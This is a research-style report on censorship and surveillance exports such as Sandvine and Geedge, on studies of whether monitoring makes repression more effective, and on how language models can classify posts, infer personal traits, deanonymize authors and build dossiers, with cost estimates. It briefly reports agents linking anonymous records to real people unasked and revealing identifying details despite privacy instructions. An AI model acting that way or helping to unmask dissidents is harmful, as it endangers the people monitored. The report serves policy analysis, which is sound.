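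Sandvine, from the same Canadian city as Netsweeper, sold deep packet inspection equipment that internet providers use to manage traffic. In March 2018 Citizen Lab reported that someone was using it in Turkey to deliver government spyware. Belarus used Sandvine's equipment to block websites during the protests that followed the August 2020 election. Sandvine cancelled the Belarus deal that September, calling the blocking a human rights violation. The blocking continued, and in May 2021 the authorities blocked Tut.by, the country's most popular independent news site.

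Pressure on Sandvine peaked in February 2024, when the United States put it on a sanctions list, citing its sales to Egypt. It came off the list that October, after leaving several dozen countries and promising to "focus on servicing democracies", according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025). The company now trades as AppLogic Networks. Its retreat was far broader than Websense's or Blue Coat's, and shows that a government can force a supplier out of many markets at once. It isn't clear whether Egypt or Turkey blocked any less afterwards.

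Pakistan offers better evidence of what follows a withdrawal, because the next supplier's internal files leaked. Citizen Lab had already found Netsweeper there in 2013. In 2018 the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority issued a tender for a national Web Monitoring System that would crawl the internet and find "immoral" content by keyword. The technology of the time wasn't good enough to do this, according to Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025), but the system, which used Sandvine's technology, did block websites. Trade records in Amnesty's *Pakistan* (2025) show that Sandvine had shipped equipment to at least three Pakistani companies with a history of government work.

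Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) attributes this to pressure from American sanctions, but the United States didn't list Sandvine until February 2024. The Globe and Mail attributes the exit to growing scrutiny of Sandvine's work there, which fits the dates better.

### Geedge takes over

The replacement was Geedge Networks, a Beijing company founded in 2018 by Fang Binxing, who is known as the father of China's Great Firewall. More than 100,000 of its internal documents leaked in 2024. A group of newsrooms and rights organisations studied them for about a year and published its findings in September 2025.

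Amnesty International found that the early version of Geedge's system reused Sandvine's hardware, along with American devices from Niagara Networks that tap fibre-optic cables. A Hamson, one of the three Pakistani companies that had received Sandvine's shipments, helped install and maintain the Chinese replacement. AppLogic told The Globe and Mail that it was not aware of Geedge, and that any reused hardware was off-the-shelf equipment with no capability unique to Sandvine. If so, the government lost Sandvine's software and expertise when the company left, but could run another company's software on machines it already owned.

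Pakistan's censorship did not fall. According to an internal Geedge document from December 2023, the system had 650,000 web address entries and equipment at several points on the network, including an international cable landing station. Global Voices reports that the telecom authority acknowledged more than 100,000 instances of content blocking. The new system also became better at detecting tools for evading censorship, such as VPNs, which send a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to another network. There are no comparable figures for the Sandvine years, so it's hard to say how much the blocking grew.

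Suppliers can also return under other names. Nokia Siemens Networks sold the monitoring-centre business that had embarrassed it in Iran. Amnesty International traces that business through the name Trovicor to Datafusion, a UAE company that supplied monitoring centres for Pakistan's separate phone and internet interception system. The executives behind Nexa Technologies, formerly Amesys, later acquired the business, so companies from two of the best-known scandals of 2009 to 2011 were combined under new names.

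Pakistan is the only known customer for which Geedge replaced a Western supplier that had left. The Globe and Mail found that Geedge supplied the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar with technology they had not had before. Western restraint therefore can't explain most of Geedge's growth, and more restraint would not have prevented it. Kazakhstan was the company's first foreign government client, and Ethiopia followed around 2021, during the war in Tigray. In Myanmar, Geedge helped the military junta block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp. The documents refer to a fifth foreign client only by the code A24.

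Geedge has a stronger hold over its customers than Blue Coat had over Syria. InterSecLab, a digital forensics laboratory that analysed the leak, found that Geedge employees in China manage the systems remotely. The company also shared data on its clients' internet users with students at a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Geedge sets time limits on its software with a licensing product from a subsidiary of the French company Thales. According to Amnesty's slides, Geedge's machines won't operate without this product. If that is right, a French company may be able to interrupt a Chinese firewall, but Thales denies that Geedge's software needs the product to function.

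Lantern's *CyberNarrator / vpn-thwarting*, an unsigned catalogue of findings from the leaked files, describes another form of dependence. A Geedge program collects the addresses of servers belonging to Psiphon, a circumvention tool, and updates the blocklist about once an hour. The list held roughly 70,000 addresses at one point. If the updates stopped, users could soon connect through Psiphon's new servers. The catalogue may contain errors, but this account is plausible because circumvention tools change their servers to avoid blocking.

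Geedge could therefore do its customers real damage by leaving, but it has shown no sign of wanting to. The pressures that worked on Western suppliers are also weaker on Geedge. It works with Chinese state bodies, and it openly sells network control, so it has no school or office customers to lose.

### What Geedge's system can do to one user

A proxy log like Syria's identifies a connection, but someone still has to look up the subscriber. Geedge's product does that lookup too. Telecom operators can install its core component, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, to scan, filter or block almost all of a country's internet traffic, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*. Amnesty International found that in Pakistan the operator can use the national identity database to see who visited a website and from which phone and SIM card.

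The system probably identifies users as Lantern describes, by reading mobile companies' RADIUS session records to match each internet address to a phone number. A standard session record has fields for the phone number, the SIM card and the handset. If Lantern is right, Geedge made identification a normal part of the log, whereas Blue Coat left customers to add it themselves.

Once the operator has identified someone, it can read that person's unencrypted email and insert spyware into the unencrypted web pages they visit. OSnews' *China is selling its Great Firewall censorship tools to countries* quotes a longer list of capabilities from InterSecLab, which includes tracking a mobile subscriber's location in real time and giving individual users reputation scores based on what they do online.

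The most detailed profiling comes from a Xinjiang project that began in 2022, in which Geedge tested Cyber Narrator. The software maps a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups, apps and the websites they visit. Global Voices describes alerts triggered when a chosen person enters a particular area, changes SIM card, makes an international call or opens a foreign social media app. The system can also track the locations of a monitored group's members and detect unusual gatherings.

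These descriptions come mostly from Geedge's own files, which are better evidence of what it built or offered than of how its customers used it. Lantern places Cyber Narrator servers in a data centre in Yangon, but that doesn't mean Myanmar's police receive the same alerts as Xinjiang's. The files also don't connect any particular arrest in Pakistan to the system. A Pakistani journalist told Amnesty International that after he published a story on corruption, the authorities questioned people he had contacted, even on WhatsApp, about why he had called. But they could have learned of those contacts from Geedge's system, the separate interception system or an informer.

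In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million domain names from the leak and checked them for censorship in five locations. They found about 319,000 censored, of which 93.7% were missing from both of the lists that researchers most often use, one of popular websites and one that Citizen Lab maintains. Earlier comparisons of blocking before and after a supplier left relied on far shorter lists, so they could easily have missed an increase or decrease in blocking.

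Antipov reported on a Russian security news site in August 2026 (*Слив исходников, 500 репозиториев и баг с DNS*) that researchers had assembled a copy of the firewall from the leaked source code. The code is now public, so a government with capable engineers could in principle do the same without a contract or a licence, though it would then have to find new VPN servers itself.

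## Did filtering and online monitoring make repression more effective?

The number of websites a government blocks reflects how hard it tried to censor, but not what it gained. Blocking can help a government by changing what people read, and monitoring can help the police decide whom to arrest. There is good evidence that blocking keeps most people in China away from banned material. There is fairly good evidence from China and Syria that governments with more information about individuals repress more selectively. It is less clear that either effect prevents protests, and the best study of that question concerns facial recognition. None of this research isolates the effect of a commercial filter such as Netsweeper's.

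### What Chinese censors delete

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, tested many writers' assumption that the purpose of Chinese censorship was to remove criticism of the government. Their software downloaded 3.7 million social media posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors reached them, then kept checking which ones had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online video game. The researchers analysed a random sample of about 127,000.

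Censors removed about 13% of posts overall. A topic's political sensitivity was a poor predictor of deletion. Censors removed 24% of posts on the topics that the researchers had rated most sensitive and 16% of posts on those rated least sensitive.

Deletion depended much more on whether a post was about an event that might bring a crowd together than on whether it criticised the government. For three such events, including Ai Weiwei's arrest and protests in Inner Mongolia, censors deleted about 80% of the posts that took a side, whether they attacked the government or supported it. For three policy subjects, including the one-child policy and rising food prices, they deleted about 10%, again regardless of side. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodine in salt protected against radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province. The rumour had nothing to do with the government,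 but censors deleted many of the posts about it. The exceptions to this pattern were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they deleted heavily all the time.

This is strong evidence of what the government feared, but it doesn't show whether deleting the posts prevented any protests. Most deletions happened within 24 hours, so some people would have read the posts first. King and colleagues also couldn't see what keyword filters had already stopped, or what people had been too frightened to write.

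*Dilemma of Criticism*, an article on Chinese media censorship, quotes an earlier researcher, Tai, who held instead that the Communist Party tends to ban news that threatens its legitimacy. Both explanations could be right, because Tai's is about news and King and colleagues' is about social media posts.

Individual websites employed up to 1,000 censors each to read posts by hand. King and colleagues thought no software of the time could come close to the censors' accuracy.

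### Why leaky censorship still works

A determined reader in China could get past the Great Firewall with a VPN or a similar tool, which was either free or cost up to $25 a month. By one estimate, only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one.

Margaret Roberts, who co-wrote the deletion study, explained in a 2018 book why such a leaky system works. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) summarises her argument. The government adds friction, for example by slowing connections, and relies on most people not wanting the material enough to put up with it. It puts most of its pressure on the companies that carry information, so ordinary readers meet few outright bans. It can also add friction when it matters most, as when it cuts off some of the cheaper VPNs during the national legislature's annual meeting in March.

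Chen and Yang ran an experiment that removed most of the expense and effort of getting around censorship. They recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and set aside the 331 who already used a tool to do this. They randomly chose about two-thirds of the rest to receive 18 months of free access to a fast, normally expensive tool that took less than a minute to set up.

Among students who received only the tool, 55% activated it, whereas 86% of students who won a free account on a Chinese video service activated the account within a week. Even among the tool's active users, fewer than 5% regularly visited foreign news sites.

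Other students received the tool and four months of encouragement to read foreign news. For the first two months, they got newsletters about foreign news sites, which had little effect. Quizzes followed that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. Students in this group who had activated the tool then spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site. That is not trivial, since paying subscribers in the United States averaged about 13 minutes. The students kept reading after the payments stopped, and about 23% of the group later paid to renew their access.

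Reading foreign news made the students more sceptical of the government, more pessimistic about the economy and more likely to plan on studying abroad, but it didn't make them more likely to plan on protesting.

These results support Roberts's view that censorship can work even when people can get around it, but they also suggest that friction is only part of the reason. Most students ignored foreign news even when it was free and easy to reach. Chen and Yang attribute this largely to students underestimating the value of news sources they had never used, which would explain why paying students to read them for a short period had a lasting effect. If they are right, handing out VPNs will achieve little by itself, and Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look."

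The students in Chen and Yang's experiment mostly came from an elite university, so other Chinese people may respond differently. About a quarter of them dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates with and without the treatment. The experiment was also too small to provoke a government response. What the students learned spread only modestly: when a student who actively read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In Chen and Yang's model, censored news would spread through the whole student population if every student received both the tool for bypassing censorship and the encouragement to read foreign news, but not if many more students received the tool alone.

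### When blocking backfires

Friction works less well on sites people already use. Chen and Yang cite research by Hobbs and Roberts showing that when China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, demand for circumvention tools jumped and many Instagram users then visited other blocked websites for the first time. China also blocked *The Economist* in April 2016, during Chen and Yang's experiment, over its coverage of the country's leaders. A group of students who noticed the block began spending significantly more time on the site.

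The backlash shows that people can respond to a sudden block by learning how to get around all the others, but it doesn't show that they went on to protest.

### Internet access and targeted killing in Syria

A government that cuts off internet access also loses information, because its police can no longer read people's online messages. The political scientist Anita Gohdes studied this trade-off in the Syrian civil war. She used machine learning to sort more than 60,000 records of killings by the regime into targeted killings, which singled out particular people, and untargeted ones. She compared both kinds with internet access in each region over time.

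Gohdes (2020) argues in *Repression Technology* that online communication gave the regime intelligence about whom to attack, particularly in areas it didn't fully control. Where the regime restricted access, more of its violence was indiscriminate. In early results presented at a hackers' congress, Gohdes (2014) estimated that about one in four killings was targeted where the internet was fully accessible.

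The pattern fits her explanation, but a comparison of regions can't show how the regime found any particular victim. The regime influenced who had access, and it may have left the internet on in places where it also had more informers. It may also have cut connections before shelling an area, in which case a lack of intelligence wouldn't explain the indiscriminate deaths. Some deaths also went undocumented, and if people could report the circumstances of a killing more easily when they were online, targeted killings would appear more common in connected areas than they were. A higher share of targeted killings also doesn't necessarily mean more deaths in total.

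Gohdes also found that the regime killed more people during internet shutdowns. The regime may not have caused one of these, in late 2012, which Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, blamed on a failed American hacking operation. Gohdes told the Electronic Frontier Foundation that this outage did not seem to explain the result. Her later book extends the argument to other countries. According to the CPH Tech Policy Brief on the book, national internet disruptions are associated with more state repression worldwide. A review on the blog abuaardvark points out that an open network can help people protest but also help the state pick targets, while a closed one can lead the state to attack people indiscriminately.

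### More surveillance and more political prisoners in China

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) offers a theory of what governments do with better information. A dictator usually can't tell committed opponents from people who are only mildly unhappy, because both have reason to hide their opinions. One solution is to spend on welfare and public services for everyone, which won't win over the committed opponents but may stop the others from joining them. If surveillance can identify the committed opponents, the government can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

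Xu tested this using China's Golden Shield Project, a police programme that includes the Great Firewall. Its first phase built population databases, systems for tracking identity cards and some tools for monitoring the internet. For example, if someone on a blacklist of petitioners bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey.

About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005 and about 280 had not. Xu compared how spending changed in the counties of each group, using a method called difference-in-differences, which assumes that spending in both groups would have followed the same trend without the new system. By this estimate, counties with a finished system spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. A second method, which allows for the possibility that past spending influenced where the system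 was built, gives 3.6%. A third, which gives more weight to comparison counties with similar earlier trends, gives 6.9%. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Xu had only two years of data after 2005, and police budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime.

Xu's second test examined whether street cameras led to more political detentions. From 2006 the government chose about 660 counties and city districts to pilot a camera network, which came into use in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Using a list of 4,531 detentions, Xu found that the pilot areas each detained about 0.1 more people a year than other areas. The average was only 0.13, so he describes this as nearly doubling the number. The list certainly misses some prisoners, but the two groups of areas had followed almost identical trends before the last wave of cameras, which makes it more likely that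 the cameras caused the difference.

By 2017 the gap had closed. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the cameras. He can't distinguish between these explanations with his data, so the change could reflect either a success or a failure for the government.

The evidence that governments cut back on benefits is weaker. Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties that had finished the first phase. But Xu's analysis of the camera pilots relied partly on measures such as grain and cotton harvests, which depend on many things besides a government's wish to buy support. The pilots had no clear effect on the number of welfare centres or school pupils.

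Xu's finding about prisoners comes from street cameras, although the study is often cited as evidence about online surveillance. The finding also holds when he leaves out the roughly 11% of detentions related to the internet. It supports the broader claim that a state arrests more opponents when it can identify and locate people more easily.

A case from Venezuela, which Xu also discusses, shows that a list of names can do harm without internet monitoring. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and distributed them to officials in a searchable program called Maisanta. After the list came out, the earnings of people identified as opponents fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

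### Facial recognition and protest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked in *AI-tocracy* whether surveillance reduces unrest. They matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local police contracts for facial-recognition software. Police bought more of the software in the quarter after unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading, because the places with the most software would also have the most unrest.

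The researchers used the weather to address this problem. They worked out which local conditions, such as thunder or rain, made unrest more or less likely, especially on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Because police cannot control the weather, the researchers could then test whether conditions that favoured unrest led to less of it where police had already bought more facial recognition.

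Filtering and online monitoring did make repression more effective. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much each quantity typically varies. Where police had an average amount of facial recognition, an increase of one standard deviation in protest-friendly weather raised unrest by about 0.92. Where they had one standard deviation more facial recognition, the same change in weather raised unrest by only about 0.69, a quarter less. A larger combined stock of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the effect of the weather by more than half. Cameras alone had no such effect, nor did facial recognition bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools. Being able to identify people probably helped the police.

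This is the best evidence that identifying people prevents some protests, though it is less decisive than the headline figure suggests. The margin of error on the main estimate runs from almost no reduction to about half. The weather was effectively random, but police forces chose how much software to buy, and those that bought more may also have changed their methods in other ways. The method also measures how strongly unrest responds to the weather, not the total amount of unrest. In average weather, places had more unrest when their combined stock of software and cameras was larger, perhaps because they had bought it in response to unrest. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

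They also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying the software, and that more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This fits Morozov's guess that automation would move police officers into analysis, although total hiring also fell.

### Do people censor themselves when they think they are watched?

Surveillance can also work without arrests if it frightens people into keeping quiet, as seems to have happened with the flash mobs in Minsk. The best tests of this effect again come from China. In a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reported an experiment in which both digital surveillance and human informers deterred people from taking part in politics. A national survey and a natural experiment following the 2015 explosion in Tianjin supported this finding. Xu argues that digital surveillance does less damage to people's trust in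 the government because it feels less intrusive than an informer. If so, the government can expand it without much resistance.

Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, found that monitoring made Chinese citizens more likely to follow everyday rules, but that the effect faded as they got used to it and reassessed the risk of disobeying. The fear of surveillance may last longer among dissidents, because the punishment for organising a protest can be far worse than for breaking an everyday rule.

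Chen and Yang found little sign of fear among their students. They asked half of them directly whether they completely trusted the central government, and 68.9% said no. They gave the other half a list of statements including that one and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal their opinion on any one statement. The estimate from this group was almost the same, at 69.7%. The students also knew that the VPN service logged their foreign browsing, but most still used it to visit pornographic websites. However, the researchers had promised them anonymity, so students who admitted distrust in the survey might still avoid expressing it in a group chat that the police could read.

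On balance, surveillance appears to discourage political activity, but it doesn't silence everyone. The size of the effect depends on what people think will happen to them if the police notice.

### When the internet helped protesters

Other research has found that the internet strengthens opposition. Beraja and colleagues cite four studies from 2018 to 2021 finding that new communication technology and social media had helped protest movements and populist parties in a wide range of countries. Tufekci makes the same case by comparing the two Tunisian protests.

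These findings are consistent with the evidence on surveillance. The studies of protest compare people who have the technology with people who don't, whereas Xu compares places with more and less surveillance at a given level of internet access. The internet could make protest easier while surveillance reverses part of that gain.

These studies don't settle Morozov and Shirky's 2010 argument over how much surveillance offsets the internet's benefits to dissidents. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, an overview of research on digital dictatorship, calls for more comparative and case studies. The evidence is especially thin on police reading what people write, the practice that worried Morozov most. The main results from Xu and from Beraja and colleagues concern databases, cameras and facial recognition, while Gohdes measured internet access and inferred that the regime was using what people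 said online.

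## What does a language model add to the surveillance of dissidents?

A web filter checks whether an address or a word is on a list. Its log may record that someone searched for "friday protest", but a police officer still has to work out what the person meant, who they are and whether the search is worth reporting. A language model can attempt all of this from the text and then draft the report. That would ease the staff shortage that limited the KGB's eavesdropping.

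States can use language models to surveil dissidents without anyone building a special product. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) points out that state surveillance systems already depend on classifying text, mapping social networks, picking out names and writing code, all of which widely available models can do.

### Translating and sorting posts

A language model can translate posts or sort them in the original language, so officers can follow exiles and minorities whose languages they can't read. With keyword filtering, someone has to compile a separate list for each language. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) lists translating and summarising foreign news among the intelligence tasks researchers have tried with models. But most of the tests described below used English text, so they are weak evidence of how well a model would read Uyghur or Tigrinya.

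The clearest comparison between keyword lists and models comes from public health. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, collected 492 tweets containing "fenty", which can mean the drug fentanyl or a make-up brand. Only 6.7% were about opioids, so a keyword list that includes "fenty" would flag all 492 and be wrong on roughly 14 of every 15.

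Researchers usually score such systems with a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are relevant, with recall, the share of relevant posts that the system flags. The best keyword list scored 0.126 on "fenty", while the four models scored between 0.824 and 0.972.

Carpenter and colleagues also tested the models on tweets in which drug slang was replaced with the names of Pokémon characters, which a keyword search for drug terms would miss. The models still found 59% of the drug-related tweets on average, and 98% of the tweets they flagged were about drugs. Half of the tweets in this test were about drugs, so precision would be lower in a real stream of posts, where such tweets are rarer. If political code words work like drug slang, someone who calls a protest a "picnic" is less safe than in 2011, but a new code word would still often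 go unnoticed.

Chinese may be harder for models because many of its words sound alike. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded language in Chinese online reviews. On ambiguous homophones, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of 0.63, and two small open-weight models scored 0.30 or less. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025), a study of disguised insults in Chinese, cites research finding that people still need to check posts whose meaning is only implied.

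Models can also sort posts by political content. The research review *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that GPT-4 did better than both experts and paid online workers at classifying political tweets. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs for Political Science Text Classification* (Hilbig, 2026) compared nine models on 34 tasks, such as identifying a text's topic or the position it takes. Five of the nine were open-weight models running on a single laptop.

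The best paid model for each task beat the best laptop model by an average of only 0.015 in F1. On the simplest tasks they scored almost the same, 0.740 and 0.735. On tasks with many categories, the scores fell to 0.605 and 0.555. A model can therefore answer a yes-or-no question about a post fairly well, but it would make many more mistakes if the police asked it to sort people into a dozen kinds of opponent.

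### Inferring personal details

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) did the early work on what models can infer about a writer. In *Beyond Memorization*, they gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight traits, including age, occupation, income and location. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

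GPT-4's first guess was right 85% of the time overall. It did best on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%) and worst on income (63%). After a commercial tool removed place names and other identifying details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

The researchers didn't know the users, so they had read the comments and recorded their own conclusions, sometimes with the help of a search engine. The 85% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. The agreement was still valuable because, by the researchers' estimate, the model did the work 240 times as fast and at a hundredth of the cost.

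None of the eight traits was political opinion, but the main danger to a dissident is that ordinary details, combined, can reveal who they are. Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87% of the US population.

*SPARC* (2026) notes that the earlier datasets for this kind of inference contained only written social media posts. They therefore can't show how well a model would do with transcripts of tapped phone calls.

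### Naming the person behind an account

Newer studies test whether a model can identify an anonymous user by name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used agents, which are models that can search the web and carry out several steps unaided. The researchers chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, then removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%) and wrongly named 25. It gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

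In another test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They made the system strict enough that 99% of its matches were correct. It still found 45.1% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method developed to identify people from their film ratings. The older method needs data in a fixed format, whereas a language model can work from whatever people write.

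These users had linked their accounts publicly, so they weren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues accept that most pseudonymous people would be harder to identify. People who write more are also much easier to identify. The researchers split Reddit users' posts about films into two artificial accounts and tried to match them. When 90% of the matches they made were correct, they had matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both accounts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

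In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) ran a similar test on 822 invented interviews, each based on a real person who had answered questions publicly on Reddit. The five best agents, two of which used open-weight models, each named 47% to 48% of the people. When the six strongest agents said they were highly confident, they were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an investigator could discard most of the wrong guesses.

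Wen and Li also tried to identify the participants in 1,250 real interviews about work, which the AI company Anthropic had published without names. They verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. They used a smaller model and had no answer key, so they may have missed some. For an ordinary person with little about them online, 3.4% is probably still a better guide to the risk than 47%.

A model can sometimes recognise an author without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, with no web access and no list of suspects. Their main test used 15,136 confidential reviews that researchers had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right reviewer for 55%. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments.

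The model could do this because it had learned how these people write, and what they write about, from other texts in its training data. It was right 69% of the time for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same Reddit community over the past year, but only 2% of the time for people with no recent activity there. An anonymous account may therefore give little protection to an exiled journalist with hundreds of published articles, though a student posting a first complaint is much safer from this method.

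Police may also have a list of suspects, which makes an author easier to identify. When Desai and colleagues gave the model the conference's public list of reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Having another model rewrite a text protected its author only partly, reducing an earlier Claude model's accuracy on Reddit from 17% to 10%.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes linked anonymous records to particular people without being asked to, while doing an unrelated task.

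For good ethical reasons, none of these studies tried to unmask real dissidents. Their subjects were mostly programmers, academics and active Reddit users, who write a lot in English and leave long public records. Someone who keeps a separate account for politics and never mentions work or family on it would be harder to identify.

### From summary to dossier

Once it has sorted the posts and suggested who wrote them, a model can summarise the material for an officer, either as an alert about one post or as a dossier that combines years of them. The dossier already interprets the material, so an officer with no technical training can read it, whereas a Syrian proxy log gave investigators a list of addresses to interpret themselves.

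Researchers have measured this step less well than the others. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which agents collected public information about people and produced comprehensive profiles for 88% of them. In *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), people checked every fact that agents gathered about 30 consenting computer scientists, but these scientists were chosen because so much reliable public information about them was available. An agent would find less about a dissident with a small public record, and it might fill the gaps with guesses.

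*CyberThreat-Eval* warns that models invent facts when they write intelligence reports. They can also leave out important ones. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes chatbots that were good at recognising whether a text concerned a security threat but systematically missed the names and technical details in it.

Recent models seem more reliable. Desai and colleagues asked their models to explain guesses about the conference reviewers, then had a model with web search check 5,414 factual claims from the explanations. It found support for 96% of them. At that rate, a dossier of 25 claims would include one unsupported claim on average, and an officer could not easily tell which one.

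Telling a model to protect people's privacy doesn't reliably stop it from writing a dossier. When Wen and Li gave their agents this instruction, the average share of people they named fell from 75% to 22% on a sample of 143 interviews. But in 58% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, it still described the person in some detail, including their job and employer. That would often be enough for an officer to find the name.

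### What it costs to read a million posts a day

Suppose a security service wants to check a million short posts a day for signs of a planned protest. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. If each post has 30 words, or about 40 tokens, the service would pay for 40 million tokens a day, plus the instructions it sends with each post.

Hilbig's tests provide a price for this kind of work, including the instructions. At the list prices of May 2026, 16,425 classifications cost about $4 with OpenAI's small gpt-5.4-nano and would have cost about $71 with its larger gpt-5.5. For a million posts, that gives:

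- gpt-5.4-nano: $4 ÷ 16,425 × 1,000,000 = about $244 a day
- gpt-5.5: $71 ÷ 16,425 × 1,000,000 = about $4,320 a day

Now suppose people do the reading. At 240 words a minute, a 30-word post takes 7.5 seconds to read. If deciding what to do with it takes another 2.5 seconds, an analyst can check 360 posts an hour, or 2,880 in an eight-hour day. The service would need about 350 analysts. It would need about 2,400 if they read as carefully as Staab and colleagues, who spent about 112 hours on 5,814 comments.

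| Who or what reads the posts | Assumption | Needed for a million posts a day |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | $4 for 16,425 posts | $244 |
| gpt-5.5 | $71 for 16,425 posts | $4,320 |
| gpt-5.5 at the discount for delayed answers | $14.13 for 7,605 posts | $1,860 |
| Fastest open-weight model in Hilbig's test | 500 posts in 5 minutes on a laptop | 7 laptops |
| Most accurate open-weight model in Hilbig's test | 500 posts in 29 minutes on a laptop | 41 laptops |
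| Analysts reading quickly | 360 posts an hour | About 350 people |
| Analysts reading carefully | 52 posts an hour | About 2,400 people |

The faster analysts would have to work for about 9 cents an hour to match the price of the small model, and for $1.56 an hour to match the larger one. The larger model was only slightly more accurate in Hilbig's tests, with an average F1 of 0.660, compared with 0.632 for the small one.

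Doubling the tokens in each request, for instance with longer instructions or a language that uses more tokens per word, would roughly double the bill. Desai and colleagues paid $27 per 1,000 documents, averaging 751 words each, to have the newer GPT-6.1 Sol judge whether a person or an AI had written them and explain why. At that rate, processing a million documents a day would cost $27,000 a day. People reading at 240 words a minute would need about 52,000 hours to read each day's documents, or a day's work for 6,500 analysts.

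Finding out who wrote the suspicious posts could easily cost more than reading every post. If the model flags 1% of a million posts a day, investigating 10,000 different authors with an agent that costs $1 to $4 per person would cost $10,000 to $40,000 a day. A service with a limited budget would still have to choose its targets, but it could do so after reading everyone's posts. Checking the 10,000 flagged posts by hand would take four analysts, or 18 if the model flagged 5% of posts.

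Chinese websites already employed large teams of censors, so a rich state could pay people to read a million posts a day. The savings matter more to a poorer government, or to one that wants to read 100 million posts a day. Reading that many would take about 35,000 analysts, while the small model could do it for about $24,400 a day.

### The posts still have to come from somewhere

A language model's ability to analyse text is largely independent of the platform the text comes from. The same model can read a Facebook post, messages from a seized phone and the transcript of a tapped call, while an internet filter handles only the traffic that passes through its network. Lermen and colleagues emphasise that their method works on ordinary text from any site.

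A language model can't analyse messages that the police don't have. To get them, the police may need to scrape a website, buy data, recruit an informant, seize a device or tap a telephone network. Encryption still protects messages in transit. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) describes how a government monitoring exiles might obtain camera footage or biometric records from other countries through security agreements or hacking.

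Monitoring several platforms at once therefore takes several sources of data. *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (2026), by the same authors, cites a reported Egyptian system that scans six services, including Facebook, WhatsApp and Viber, for 26 categories of content, such as calls for protests. The paper doesn't explain how the system gets WhatsApp messages, which would be much harder to obtain than public Facebook posts.

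Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that America's National Security Agency collected more data than it could analyse, and that language models now remove this obstacle. Ball, who worked on the Edward Snowden story for the *Guardian*, recalls that after Snowden exposed the agency's mass surveillance, it struggled to show Congress any successes. Its best example was that the programme had helped to catch someone sending $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabab. An agency that already has a large archive would benefit first from language models, because it could apply a new model to data it collected years ago.

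An American case from 2016 shows how a platform can restrict collection. Geofeedia sold police forces a tool for monitoring social media. Cagle reported for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that the company had marketed it as a way to monitor activists and protesters. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2016), Facebook gave Geofeedia a feed of public posts about events such as protests, Twitter gave it a searchable database of public tweets, and Instagram gave it public photos, with any locations users had tagged.

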